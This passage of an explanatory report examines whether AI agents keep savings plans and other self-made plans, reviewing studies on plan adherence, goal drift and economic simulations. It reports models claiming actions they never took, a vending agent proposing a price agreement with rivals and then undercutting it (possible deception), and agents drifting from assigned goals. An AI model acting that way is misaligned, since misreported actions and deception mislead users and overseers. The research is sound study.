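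The agent whose income halves receives only 150 tokens in month 4. It saves nothing that month and 150 in each of the last two months, so that it can spend 150 in all three. It changes its plan because of new information, so it is still time-consistent. The forgetful agent loses its note about the licence after month 3 and then has no reason to keep saving.

The final balances are misleading here because the agent with present bias reaches the target, while the one that only miscounts the months does not. The monthly deposits are more informative, especially if the agent restates its plan each month. An agent with present bias deposits less than its latest plan from the first month, and it keeps raising the deposits it plans for later. A researcher can check for the other causes by stating how many months remain, holding income fixed and displaying the target.

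An agent can save too little and still keep its plan. Another agent might plan to save only 50 tokens a month and do so. It would finish with 300 tokens, as many as the forgetful agent, and be unable to renew the licence. It may discount the future heavily or have misjudged what the licence is worth. Researchers could compare its savings with those under a best policy to see that it saved too little, but they would need a record of its plan to know that it had intended to save that amount.

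Real models make arithmetic errors in problems like this. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, included questions about spreading spending over time. In 36.2 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers to these questions, the model discounted two years of income as if it all arrived after one year. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, two payments of 100 are worth 197 today, and this mistake makes them worth 198. An error that small would hardly change what an agent saves. Newer models did well when *EconEvals* gave them an interest rate to apply, although an agent that manages money for months has many more chances to make a mistake.

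### Saving advice for a simulated lifetime

Some of the most detailed evidence about what a model would plan to save comes from its advice to people. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year, GPT-5.2 answered one of the requests, adapted to the simulated person's age, income and savings. A smaller model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed it exactly.

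This study provides evidence only about plans. GPT-5.2 had no money of its own to spend and no memory of the advice it had given in earlier years, so it could not keep or break a long-term plan. But its advice can be compared with the best policy, which Choukhmane and colleagues computed using a life-cycle model. The model calculates how much a person should spend each year to get the most from a lifetime of uncertain income and investment returns.

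GPT-5.2's recommended spending followed income more closely than spending in the life-cycle model. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending fell by a similar percentage even though they had sizeable savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell because people drew on those savings. GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. Thirty-one percent of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent. In retirement, more than 98 percent of its recommended withdrawals were 4 percent of a person's assets or less, while withdrawals in the life-cycle model were almost never that low.

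To reproduce this advice, the life-cycle model needed an annual discount factor of 1.034. (Choukhmane and colleagues call this factor β, but it corresponds to δ here and does not measure present bias.) A value above 1 means the person values spending next year more than spending now. The estimates were similar for GPT-5.6 Terra (1.032) and Gemini 3 Flash (1.054).

These results do not establish that the models are unusually patient. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may set high targets because people tend to fall short of them. The estimate also fell to 0.990 when they replaced people's own requests with a structured prompt that listed the person's finances and mentioned life-cycle planning. The model's apparent patience depended on the prompt, as it did in the questionnaires about money now or later.

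The conversion into dollars could also make the advice look more patient than it was. In the paper's worked example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommends investing 15 to 25 percent of income and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. The smaller model records $12,445 for shares, which is 20 percent of after-tax income, and $5,400 for bonds. The $5,400 is 12 times $450, the midpoint of the range for fun, so the smaller model seems to have counted money for going out as saving. However, the results were similar when the researchers skipped the conversion, so such errors probably don't explain the overall pattern.

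A small change to the study would test whether the advice is time-consistent. The researchers could ask GPT-5.2 how much a simulated 30-year-old should plan to save at age 40 if their income develops as expected, then compare that answer with its advice when the person turns 40 and their income has developed that way.

### Training for later income or bidding for work now

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a labour market in which agents choose between earning and investing. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bid for jobs or gave up the round to train in one of four skills. Each skill started at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a round of training closed a tenth of the remaining gap, so one round raised a skill to 0.46 and ten raised it to about 0.79. Training improved an agent's public reputation, which helped it win later jobs.

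The table shows how often eight models and two fixed rules chose to train and how much they earned, averaged over ten runs.

| Agent | Rounds spent training | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | $212 |
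| Fixed rule, "Specialist" | 20.8% | $375 |
| Fixed rule, "Greedy" | 11.1% | $284 |

The two highest-earning models rarely trained, but Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned the least. Pricing probably mattered more than training. GPT-OSS-120B won 93 percent of its bids by asking for little more than half of the client's posted budget.

Chiu and colleagues argue that an agent that reasons only one period ahead will bid too often and invest too little, and they say their ablations show this pattern. In these tests, they removed parts of a GPT-5 prompt to find out what each part contributed. The full prompt had three parts, which told the agent to assess its own abilities, study its competitors and plan for the long term. Versions with the planning part won an average of 13.9 percent of the market, compared with 11.1 percent for versions without it.

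This result suggests that planning helped agents win work. It doesn't show that the other agents bid too often, because the ablation measured market share instead of training, and the researchers did not compute a best policy. Another of their experiments gives some evidence against that, since agents with the full prompt, which made them plan ahead, trained in 7.1 percent of rounds, while agents with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step trained in 13.9 percent. The agents with the full prompt still earned more ($634 compared with $419).

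The rules of the market may explain why. An agent that bid but won no job automatically received the same training it could have chosen, in the skill that its first-choice job required. It could therefore ask a very high price for a job and either earn that price or improve its skill. Choosing to train had little advantage over such a bid, so even a far-sighted agent might rarely do it. Agents were told only that the platform "may" give feedback after a failed bid, so they would have had to discover the automatic training from their results.

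The instructions also said that the game had a 1 percent chance of ending in each round, although every run lasted 100 rounds. Training in round 95 looks worthwhile to an agent that expects about 100 more rounds, even though only five remain. A fair comparison would use the best policy given what the agent knew.

Agents invested more in training when bidding became less valuable. During simulated recessions, budgets fell to $1 and few clients posted jobs. Agents with the full prompt trained in 25.3 percent of rounds during recessions and 8.9 percent at other times. An agent that had planned to bid but trained because of a recession would have had a good reason to change its plan, like the saver whose income halved.

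This simulation nearly provides the evidence needed to compare agents' investments with their plans. The full prompt asked for an updated long-term plan in every round, and the software showed each agent its reasoning from the previous round. The logs therefore contain both the agents' plans and the choices they made. Chiu and colleagues had another model rate the quality of planning in some of their logs, but they did not report how often agents followed their plans.

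Scoring whether an agent kept its plan would require some judgement. In the paper's sample log, an agent writes that it should "consider bidding more aggressively on writing jobs" in the next round. In the sample response, it ranks a coding job first and a writing job second. It is unclear whether that ranking follows the plan, because the agent never said how many writing jobs it would pursue or at what price. A plan to save 100 tokens a month would be much easier to check.

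### A town where money stops at the businesses

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun tested whether agents spend or save money they did not expect. They simulated a town of 100 agents, modelled on Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. Agents work shifts, buy things and talk to each other, and some own businesses. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, and 18 used gpt-oss-20b.

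In nine runs, the researchers gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. At the end of these two-week runs, those agents still held 96.7 percent of the money. They had spent only about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Regmi and colleagues cite estimates that people typically spend 20 to 50 percent of such a windfall.

Regmi and colleagues call the agents savers, but nobody asked the agents what they intended to do with the money. They may have had little use for it, since the purchasing tool named in the paper is for food, and agents without a grant spent only about 1,900 rupees over the same period. The town also has no score for agents to maximise, so there is no best policy to compare their spending with. Unspent money could reflect a plan to save, a lack of things to buy or no plan at all.

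The mechanism the researchers identify is that businesses kept their extra revenue. When the researchers raised the rate of tourist arrivals 12-fold, business revenue rose 4.62-fold, because 1.5 times as many businesses traded and each took in about three times as much. Total wages hardly changed, and owners altered fewer than 1 percent of prices. Owners could have raised wages or prices, but only about 18 of the roughly 28,000 tool calls in a run used the price-setting tool. This looks more like failing to consider an option than like impatience.

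Of the 91 runs, 86 lasted two weeks, four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26 weeks. Agents' initial and final wealth had a rank correlation of 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26, so agents' wealth rankings changed more in the longer runs. Those runs did not include the grant, so we can't tell from them whether agents would eventually have spent it. Regmi and colleagues have released their logs, including tool calls and conversations, so others could look for stated intentions to save and compare them with later purchases.

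### Businesses that run for months

Business simulations give agents a clear goal, so a researcher who knows the hidden rules could in principle compute a good policy. In *EcoGym*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested agents for up to 365 simulated days in three businesses: vending, freelance work and an online content platform. Of the nine models reported, Gemini 3 Pro did best in vending and freelance work, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most daily users to the platform.

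*EcoGym* attributes the gaps between the top two models in each business to strategy and execution. On the content platform, where quantity mattered more than quality, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 643 items of average quality 0.566, while the runner-up produced 326 of average quality 0.762. In vending, Gemini 3 Flash often waited when it could have looked for new products, and it finished with about half of Gemini 3 Pro's net worth ($5,676 against $11,272). In freelance work, it wasted actions repeating the same queries.

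"Execution" here means making good use of the available actions, not carrying out a stated plan. An agent that planned to wait and then waited would score badly on execution, and one that abandoned its plan could score well. On the content platform, Gemini 3 Pro focused first on attracting users, then on moderating content and finally on paying creators. It may have planned this sequence from the start, or it may have abandoned two strategies along the way.

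Agents may also have changed strategy because they forgot their plans. Their context held only the latest 128 steps, and a vending agent could take up to four actions a day. An agent that took four actions every day would see only about the last month of its history, so a plan from January would be gone from its context by March unless the agent had repeated it.

More recent models also invest poorly in some businesses. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40,000 yuan and 20 vending machines to manage for 180 simulated days. Agents pay for stock when they order it and receive it three days later. They also pay 35 yuan each day they send someone to a machine. If they order too much, they pay for storage and the stock may expire, so each order is an investment that may not pay off.

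The five agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Four of them did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules, so a better policy than theirs existed, though the program's may not be the best one. Shi and colleagues found that agents had trouble identifying feasible actions, managing the stock they had committed to and learning from feedback. An agent can have any of these problems without present bias. The agents could also write plans in a notebook, so a researcher could compare those plans with their later orders.

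### Logged cases of abandoned plans

The best-documented case of an agent giving up on a business comes from an older model. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate, and ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218. In its best run, it consistently checked its balance, recorded sales and reordered stock.

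In its shortest run, the same model gave up after about 18 simulated days. It treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also treated ten days without sales as business failure, although the actual rule was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the charges continued.

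Present bias is a poor explanation for this, because closing the business brought no immediate reward. The agent changed its plan because of what it took to be new information, which was wrong. The agent's messages in the log make this clear, whereas a record of sales alone would have shown only that sales had stopped. On average, every model in the experiment stopped selling before its runs ended, and in some of o3-mini's runs it just waited day after day.

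The second version of the test is harder. It lasts a full simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive test in 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price for all three, then soon undercut it, according to Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the most money, $11,182 on average.

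Undercutting rivals can bring in sales immediately, while keeping to a minimum price may earn more over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's switch therefore resembles taking a smaller reward sooner. But the model may have intended to undercut its rivals all along, in which case it deceived them and kept its plan. A private note written before it sent the proposal would be better evidence of its plan.

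## How often do agents depart from plans of any kind?

Agents often depart from their plans even when no earlier reward is available. In tests on household, web and programming tasks, they carried out every step of their own plans, in order, in only 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the task. A broken savings plan is therefore weak evidence of present bias unless the researcher knows how often the same agent breaks plans when no earlier reward is available.

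### Plans that agents wrote for themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has reported bugs in real software.

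Each model worked under three conditions:

- **No plan:** The agent chose one action at a time in response to what it observed.
- **Plan as text:** The agent chose a type of plan, wrote the plan, then acted one step at a time with the plan in its context.
- **Enforced plan:** The agent chose a type of plan, and software then controlled the order of its work according to that type.

The agent could choose from four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, while a sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps as it goes. A hierarchical plan divides the task into smaller goals, each with its own steps. A search plan lists several alternatives. When software enforced a search plan, it tried each alternative separately, and a model picked the best result.

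The second condition is the most useful here because it recorded both a plan and the actions that followed, and the agent could depart from the plan. To check whether the agent kept its plan, a program removed any text in the plan that did not describe an action, then looked for an action matching each remaining step. It counted the plan as kept only if it found all the steps in the planned order. The agent could take other actions in between, and a matching action counted even if it failed.

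The table shows the percentage of plans that agents kept, overall and by the number of steps in the plan. Some figures for long plans come from very few runs.

| Tasks | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
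| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
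| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, agents kept 22 to 45 percent of their plans on the three sets of tasks other than WebArena, but Gemma kept only 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. Plan length does not explain the higher rates on WebArena. The paper attributes them to short plans, averaging fewer than four steps, but its table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about the same as for the other tasks.

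Agents kept fewer of their longer plans, partly because a single missed step counts as a broken plan. An agent with an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step correctly would keep 51 percent of three-step plans, 33 percent of five-step plans and 21 percent of seven-step plans. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld are close to these figures. Gemma's fall from 92 to 5 percent is much too steep for this to explain alone. Gemma may have lost track of longer plans, or written them for harder tasks.

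These percentages are rough, because people also find it hard to say whether an agent kept its plan. Two annotators read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, which gives a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### When departing from a plan makes sense

An agent can reasonably adjust its plan and still fail to finish the task in the same run. In one ALFWorld run, an agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. Its plan listed the fridge and the countertop as possible locations for the tomato. The agent opened the fridge, then sensibly went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. It spent its other 16 recorded actions heating the tomato, opening and closing the microwave and checking what it was carrying, and never reached the garbage can.

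The program that checked the plans could not tell these apart. It was also too strict with sequential plans. An agent that declares a sequential plan says in advance that it may revise the later steps, so revising them for a good reason is consistent with the plan, but the program still required all the original steps. DeepSeek chose sequential plans for most ALFWorld tasks, so its low score there may reflect many reasonable revisions.

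Letting agents revise their plans sometimes seems to help. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 63 percent of tasks when the software let it revise its plan and 56 percent when it had to follow a fixed one. On SWE-bench, however, Gemma fixed 17 percent of bugs when it could revise its plan and 25 percent with a fixed plan.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied a related problem in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent. The agents had instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and then validate the patch. Because the agents did not write this plan themselves, the study tests obedience more than time consistency.

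Liu and colleagues scored each run by the geometric mean of three measures: the share of planned phases that occurred, the share that occurred in the right order, and how far the agent avoided phases outside the plan. For example, an agent that only found the code and patched it would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.63. Unlike Oota and colleagues' rule, this method gives partial credit.

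GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adapt its approach to the problem's difficulty. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but often added others. Runs that fixed the bug tended to follow the plan more closely, though easy bugs alone could explain this. Experiments that changed the instructions give better evidence that the plan affects results. Agents fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and a poor plan hurt them more than having none. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, so at least some departures were probably not deliberate improvements.

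A researcher could check whether an agent that was saving tokens had a good reason to change its plan by giving a fresh instance the original plan and the new information, then asking whether the plan still makes sense. In a well-controlled savings test, nothing relevant changes, so new information can't justify taking the smaller reward.

### What changes when software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also measured whether enforcement helped agents complete their tasks. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and SWE-bench. In the fourth column, the software enforced the type of plan the model chose for each task. In the last column, it used a single type for every task, and the figure is for the type that worked best.

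| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan as text | Model's choice, enforced | Best single type, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
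| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |

The paper's headline gains are DeepSeek's results with the best single type of plan. Its success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench. These gains overstate the benefit of carrying out the type of plan the agent chose, which raised success from 48 to 72 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 42 percent on SWE-bench. On WebArena, DeepSeek did slightly worse when software enforced its choice (46 percent) than when the plan was only text (47 percent).

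Search also gave agents several attempts at each task. To check how much this mattered, the researchers let DeepSeek try each ALFWorld task three times without a plan and had the same judge pick the best attempt. DeepSeek succeeded on 53 percent of tasks this way, compared with 92 percent with search, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain.

Enforcing plans did not ensure that agents finished them either. With hierarchical plans on SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed every step in only 0.5 percent of runs, because the plans were long and the number of actions was limited. Yet this type of plan led to the most bug fixes. How the software divided up the work may have helped more than following the plan strictly.

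In the savings example, an automatic claim on the 120 tokens would stop the agent from taking the 100, whether the cause was present bias, noise or forgetting. So even if enforcement improves the results, we can't infer from the improvement why the agent broke its plans without it.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow but has no tool for scheduling one cannot keep that promise, even with perfect memory and no temptation. *Empty Commitments* measures how often models make such promises. It records what they promise and which tools they call in a single turn, but not any later choices.

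Four small open models answered 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay rent. When they had no tools and no information about when they would next run, they failed in 45.9 percent of responses. In 37.2 percent they made a promise they couldn't keep, and in 8.7 percent they claimed to have already done something they had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent, although it also judged its own replies.

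The failure rate in ordinary use may be lower than 45.9 percent. More than half of the requests came from templates, and the models failed on these about twice as often as on requests taken from voice commands (52 versus 26 percent). The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. If those replies were not counted as failures, the overall rate would be 31.5 percent.

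The models failed to act on some promises they could have kept. When the small models had a scheduling tool, they failed to call it for 7.6 percent of the promises that required it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 1.2 percent.

Telling the small models when they would run again reduced their failure rate from 45.9 to 25.0 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to call the right tool or decline the request worked better, but also made them refuse more requests they could have carried out. Having the model rewrite replies the checker flagged removed more failures and caused fewer of these refusals.

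Similar failures could distort a savings test. Suppose the environment pays out the 100 tokens in month 3 unless the agent calls a function to lock in the 120. An agent that writes "I have locked in the 120" but never calls the function will receive the 100. Its balance will match that of an agent that abandoned its plan and chose the earlier reward, so the researcher also needs to check its messages and function calls.

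### Do stated beliefs and preferences predict action?

An agent's plan may also fail to predict its choice because the agent's answers to questions don't reflect what drives its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this for beliefs about medical diagnoses. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then asked in a separate context whether they would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The decisions were hypothetical, and the models made no plans.

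If the stated probability includes everything the model has inferred about the patient, also knowing the model's decision should not help predict whether the patient has the condition. In all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, the decision did add information. Adding it reduced prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout but only about 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, so the stated probabilities of these stronger models left out relatively little.

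The models' decisions also mostly moved in the expected direction as their stated probabilities rose, and only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated this pattern. Stated beliefs therefore seem useful but incomplete as guides to action. In a savings test, an agent might say a payment is almost certain but still act as if it doubted the payer, which would make it look present-biased.

A model's preferences can be even less informative about its behavior in a different setting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94 percent of the rest.

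The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of models compared the results without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of comparisons with work done for a low-ranked one, which is not statistically distinguishable from 50 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

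The models were able to do better work. When the prompt urged them to make a strong effort, the result won 77 percent of comparisons and improved reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. They may not have believed that their essay would lead to the promised outcome. But clearly harmful outcomes tended to reduce the quality of their work, so they did not always ignore the outcome described in the prompt.

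Zhou and Ackerman's study recorded stated preferences and completed work, but no plans to wait. Its results suggest that an agent may say it prefers a larger reward without putting more effort into a long task that leads to it. They don't show that an agent would ignore its preferences when choosing directly between 100 and 120 tokens.

### Separating preferences from errors in decision-making

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed a way to estimate what an agent values together with the mistakes it makes when choosing. They call it the Preference-Behavior Model. Its central formula gives the probability that an agent chooses action a:

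P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n

Here n is the number of possible actions, and the lapse rate ε is the chance that the agent picks one at random. Otherwise, it considers only the current step with probability ω and all the remaining steps with probability 1 − ω. It chooses action a with probability p_one in the first case and p_full in the second, where it discounts later consequences by the factor δ.

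Within each case, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(αV), the noise formula used earlier, where V is the action's value. If the action repeats the agent's previous one, the model adds a number b to αV. A positive b represents a habit of repeating actions. (Abels and colleagues write β where this formula has α, but their β has nothing to do with present bias.)

In the token example, these errors can shift an agent towards the sooner reward even when its preferences have no present bias. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.95, α = 0.1, a lapse rate of 5 percent and no habit of repetition, and that 20 percent of the time it considers only the current step. In month 0, neither reward arrives in the current step, so when the agent fails to look further it chooses between them at random. It plans to wait in 70 percent of runs. In month 3, failing to look ahead makes the 120 seem worthless,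 and the agent waits in only 63 percent of runs.

Raising the later reward to 200 tokens would distinguish an agent with present bias from one that considers only the current step. The first, with β = 0.7, would value the later reward at 133 tokens and wait, but the second would still take the 100. Adding a delay to both rewards would not distinguish them, because neither reward would arrive in the current step and both agents would stop switching.

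#### Why the final round matters

Abels and colleagues recorded agents' choices in games and answers to tests, but not their plans. They applied their model to three games in which an agent and a scripted partner each had tokens to spend over one to five rounds. They also gave the agents 15 one-off tests of how much they valued their own earnings, their partner's earnings, equality and the environment. The three language models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

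Without instructions about what to value, all three models seemed to give their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the one-off tests. In the games, they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight. A limited ability to plan over several rounds could in principle explain this difference. For example, an agent might fail to predict that cooperating now would lead its partner to cooperate later.

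In the final round, however, the agent has no later rounds to plan for or responses to predict. Suppose that contributing one token returns half a token to the agent and gives its partner 0.8. An agent that values both players' earnings equally should contribute, because the partner gains 0.8 and the agent loses only 0.5. If it keeps the token, its choice is still inconsistent with its earlier answers.

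Abels and colleagues compared final-round choices and found that a model fitted only to the one-off tests consistently predicted that agents would earn less for themselves than they did. Discounting and weak planning have no direct effect in the final round, so they can't explain the whole gap. They might contribute indirectly if an agent makes a poor choice in an early round and then repeats it out of habit.

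Estimating preferences and decision errors together also predicted new choices better than assuming that agents always choose optimally. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. A low contribution could mean that an agent doesn't care about its partner, discounts future benefits or fails to consider them. Their model also has no term for present bias, so a study of savings would need to add one and include offers that distinguish present bias from one-step planning.

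### How the form of the question changes the gap

Some gaps between stated preferences and choices arise because researchers force models to express a preference they don't have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated priorities with their choices in fictional dilemmas. The study ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by each method and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

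When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one value over another in every question, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when neutral answers were allowed, meaning that the two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. Excluding these answers left only the comparisons in which the model's preference was clearer.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation instead fell to near zero or below for many models, because they gave so many neutral answers that little remained to compare. Whether a model seems consistent can therefore depend on how the researcher treats neutral answers. The dilemmas also had no real consequences, so even the second ranking reflects only what models said they would do.

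Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then gave them specific situations. They found that small changes in a prompt often reversed a model's choice. But in some of their comparisons, even a consistent person could give different answers. In one, the general question was whether people value looks over financial success in a partner, while in the specific situation the model had to choose a partner as a character called Peter, whose taste could reasonably differ from the average.

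A savings test should therefore let the agent answer "no preference" in month 0. If a nearly indifferent agent has to pick a plan then, it could easily choose differently in month 3 by chance. The researcher should also ask whether the agent itself will wait, not whether waiting is generally wise.

### What to subtract from a broken savings plan

The researcher needs to measure the background rate with the same agent, instructions and task length, because the failure rates in these studies can't simply be subtracted from the rate of broken savings plans. Gemma kept 61 percent of its plans on WebArena but only 12 percent on SWE-bench, so the rate on one task is weak evidence of the rate on another. Most of those plans also had several steps, whereas waiting for the 120 tokens may require only one decision.

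Suppose 100 agents plan in month 0 to wait for the 120 tokens, but 40 of them take the 100 tokens available in month 3 instead. In another 100 runs with the same plan, the researcher delays both rewards by a month when month 3 arrives, and 25 agents choose the smaller one. Those 25 can't have broken their plans because the smaller reward was immediately available, but noise, forgetting, miscalculation or drift over a long context may explain their choices. Only the difference between the two groups, 15 agents per 100, might be due to present bias.

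Some of those 15 agents may have considered only the current step. To test this, the researcher can repeat both versions with a later reward of 200 tokens, which agents with moderate present bias should wait for. If making the 100 tokens immediately available still leads six more agents per 100 to take them, one-step planning is a likely explanation for about six of the original 15. Some of the other nine may have doubted that the later payment would arrive, so the researcher should repeat the test with the tokens already in a locked account before attributing the remainder to present bias.

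## Do agents drift from their goals as the context grows?

An agent drifts when it moves away from its initial goal or plan as an interaction gets longer. In a savings test, drift could lead an agent with no present bias to take the 100 tokens in month 3, because by then its context contains months of other text. Experiments with models from 2024 found strong drift in some conditions. Newer models rarely drift on their own, but many continue a weaker agent's drift when they take over its history. Nearly all of these experiments compared the choices agents carried out with a goal the researchers had assigned, so they are only indirect evidence about whether agents keep their own plans.

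### The stock-trading experiment

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) developed a method that later studies have reused. An agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, assigns it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is a quarter of a year, in which the agent receives a budget, reads forecasts, and buys and sells stocks. High-growth stocks also have high emissions, so the agent can't pursue both goals at once.

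In one version, the agent trades for 30 quarters while reading news articles and emails that favour the other goal. For example, an agent with the emissions goal may read that low returns are hurting a pension fund's retirees. None of the messages contains an instruction to change goals. But once the agent begins to drift, it also receives articles praising its new direction, so the experiment can amplify a small initial departure.

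In another version, the agent pursues a temporary goal before returning to its main one. The system prompt tells it to maximise profits until the fund manages $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent has to look up the fund's size and notice when it passes the target. The researchers decide in advance when the fund will do so, after 2 to 64 quarters, and then record ten more quarters of trading. This version is the closest to a savings plan because the agent has to change its behaviour once the fund reaches the target, although the researchers wrote the plan. Another version adds competing messages after the switch.

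### How the scores work

The first score measures drift through actions. It takes the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its main goal in a run without pressure or a temporary goal, and subtracts the share in a run with them. If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget this way in the first run and 60 percent in the second, its drift score is 0.2. The maximum is 1.

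The second score measures drift through inaction, which occurs when the agent fails to sell old holdings after the temporary phase. If high-emission stocks make up 30 percent of the agent's final portfolio, compared with 5 percent in the run without a temporary phase, the score is 0.25.

Random variation in the agent's choices can raise both scores, because Arike and colleagues counted any negative difference as zero before averaging. Suppose the agent is equally likely to invest 70 or 90 percent of its budget correctly in either run, whatever messages it reads. The difference is 0.2 in a quarter of the pairs and zero or negative in the rest, so the average score is 0.05 even though the agent hasn't drifted. Random variation could therefore explain small scores, but it can't explain the largest ones.

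### Results for models from 2024

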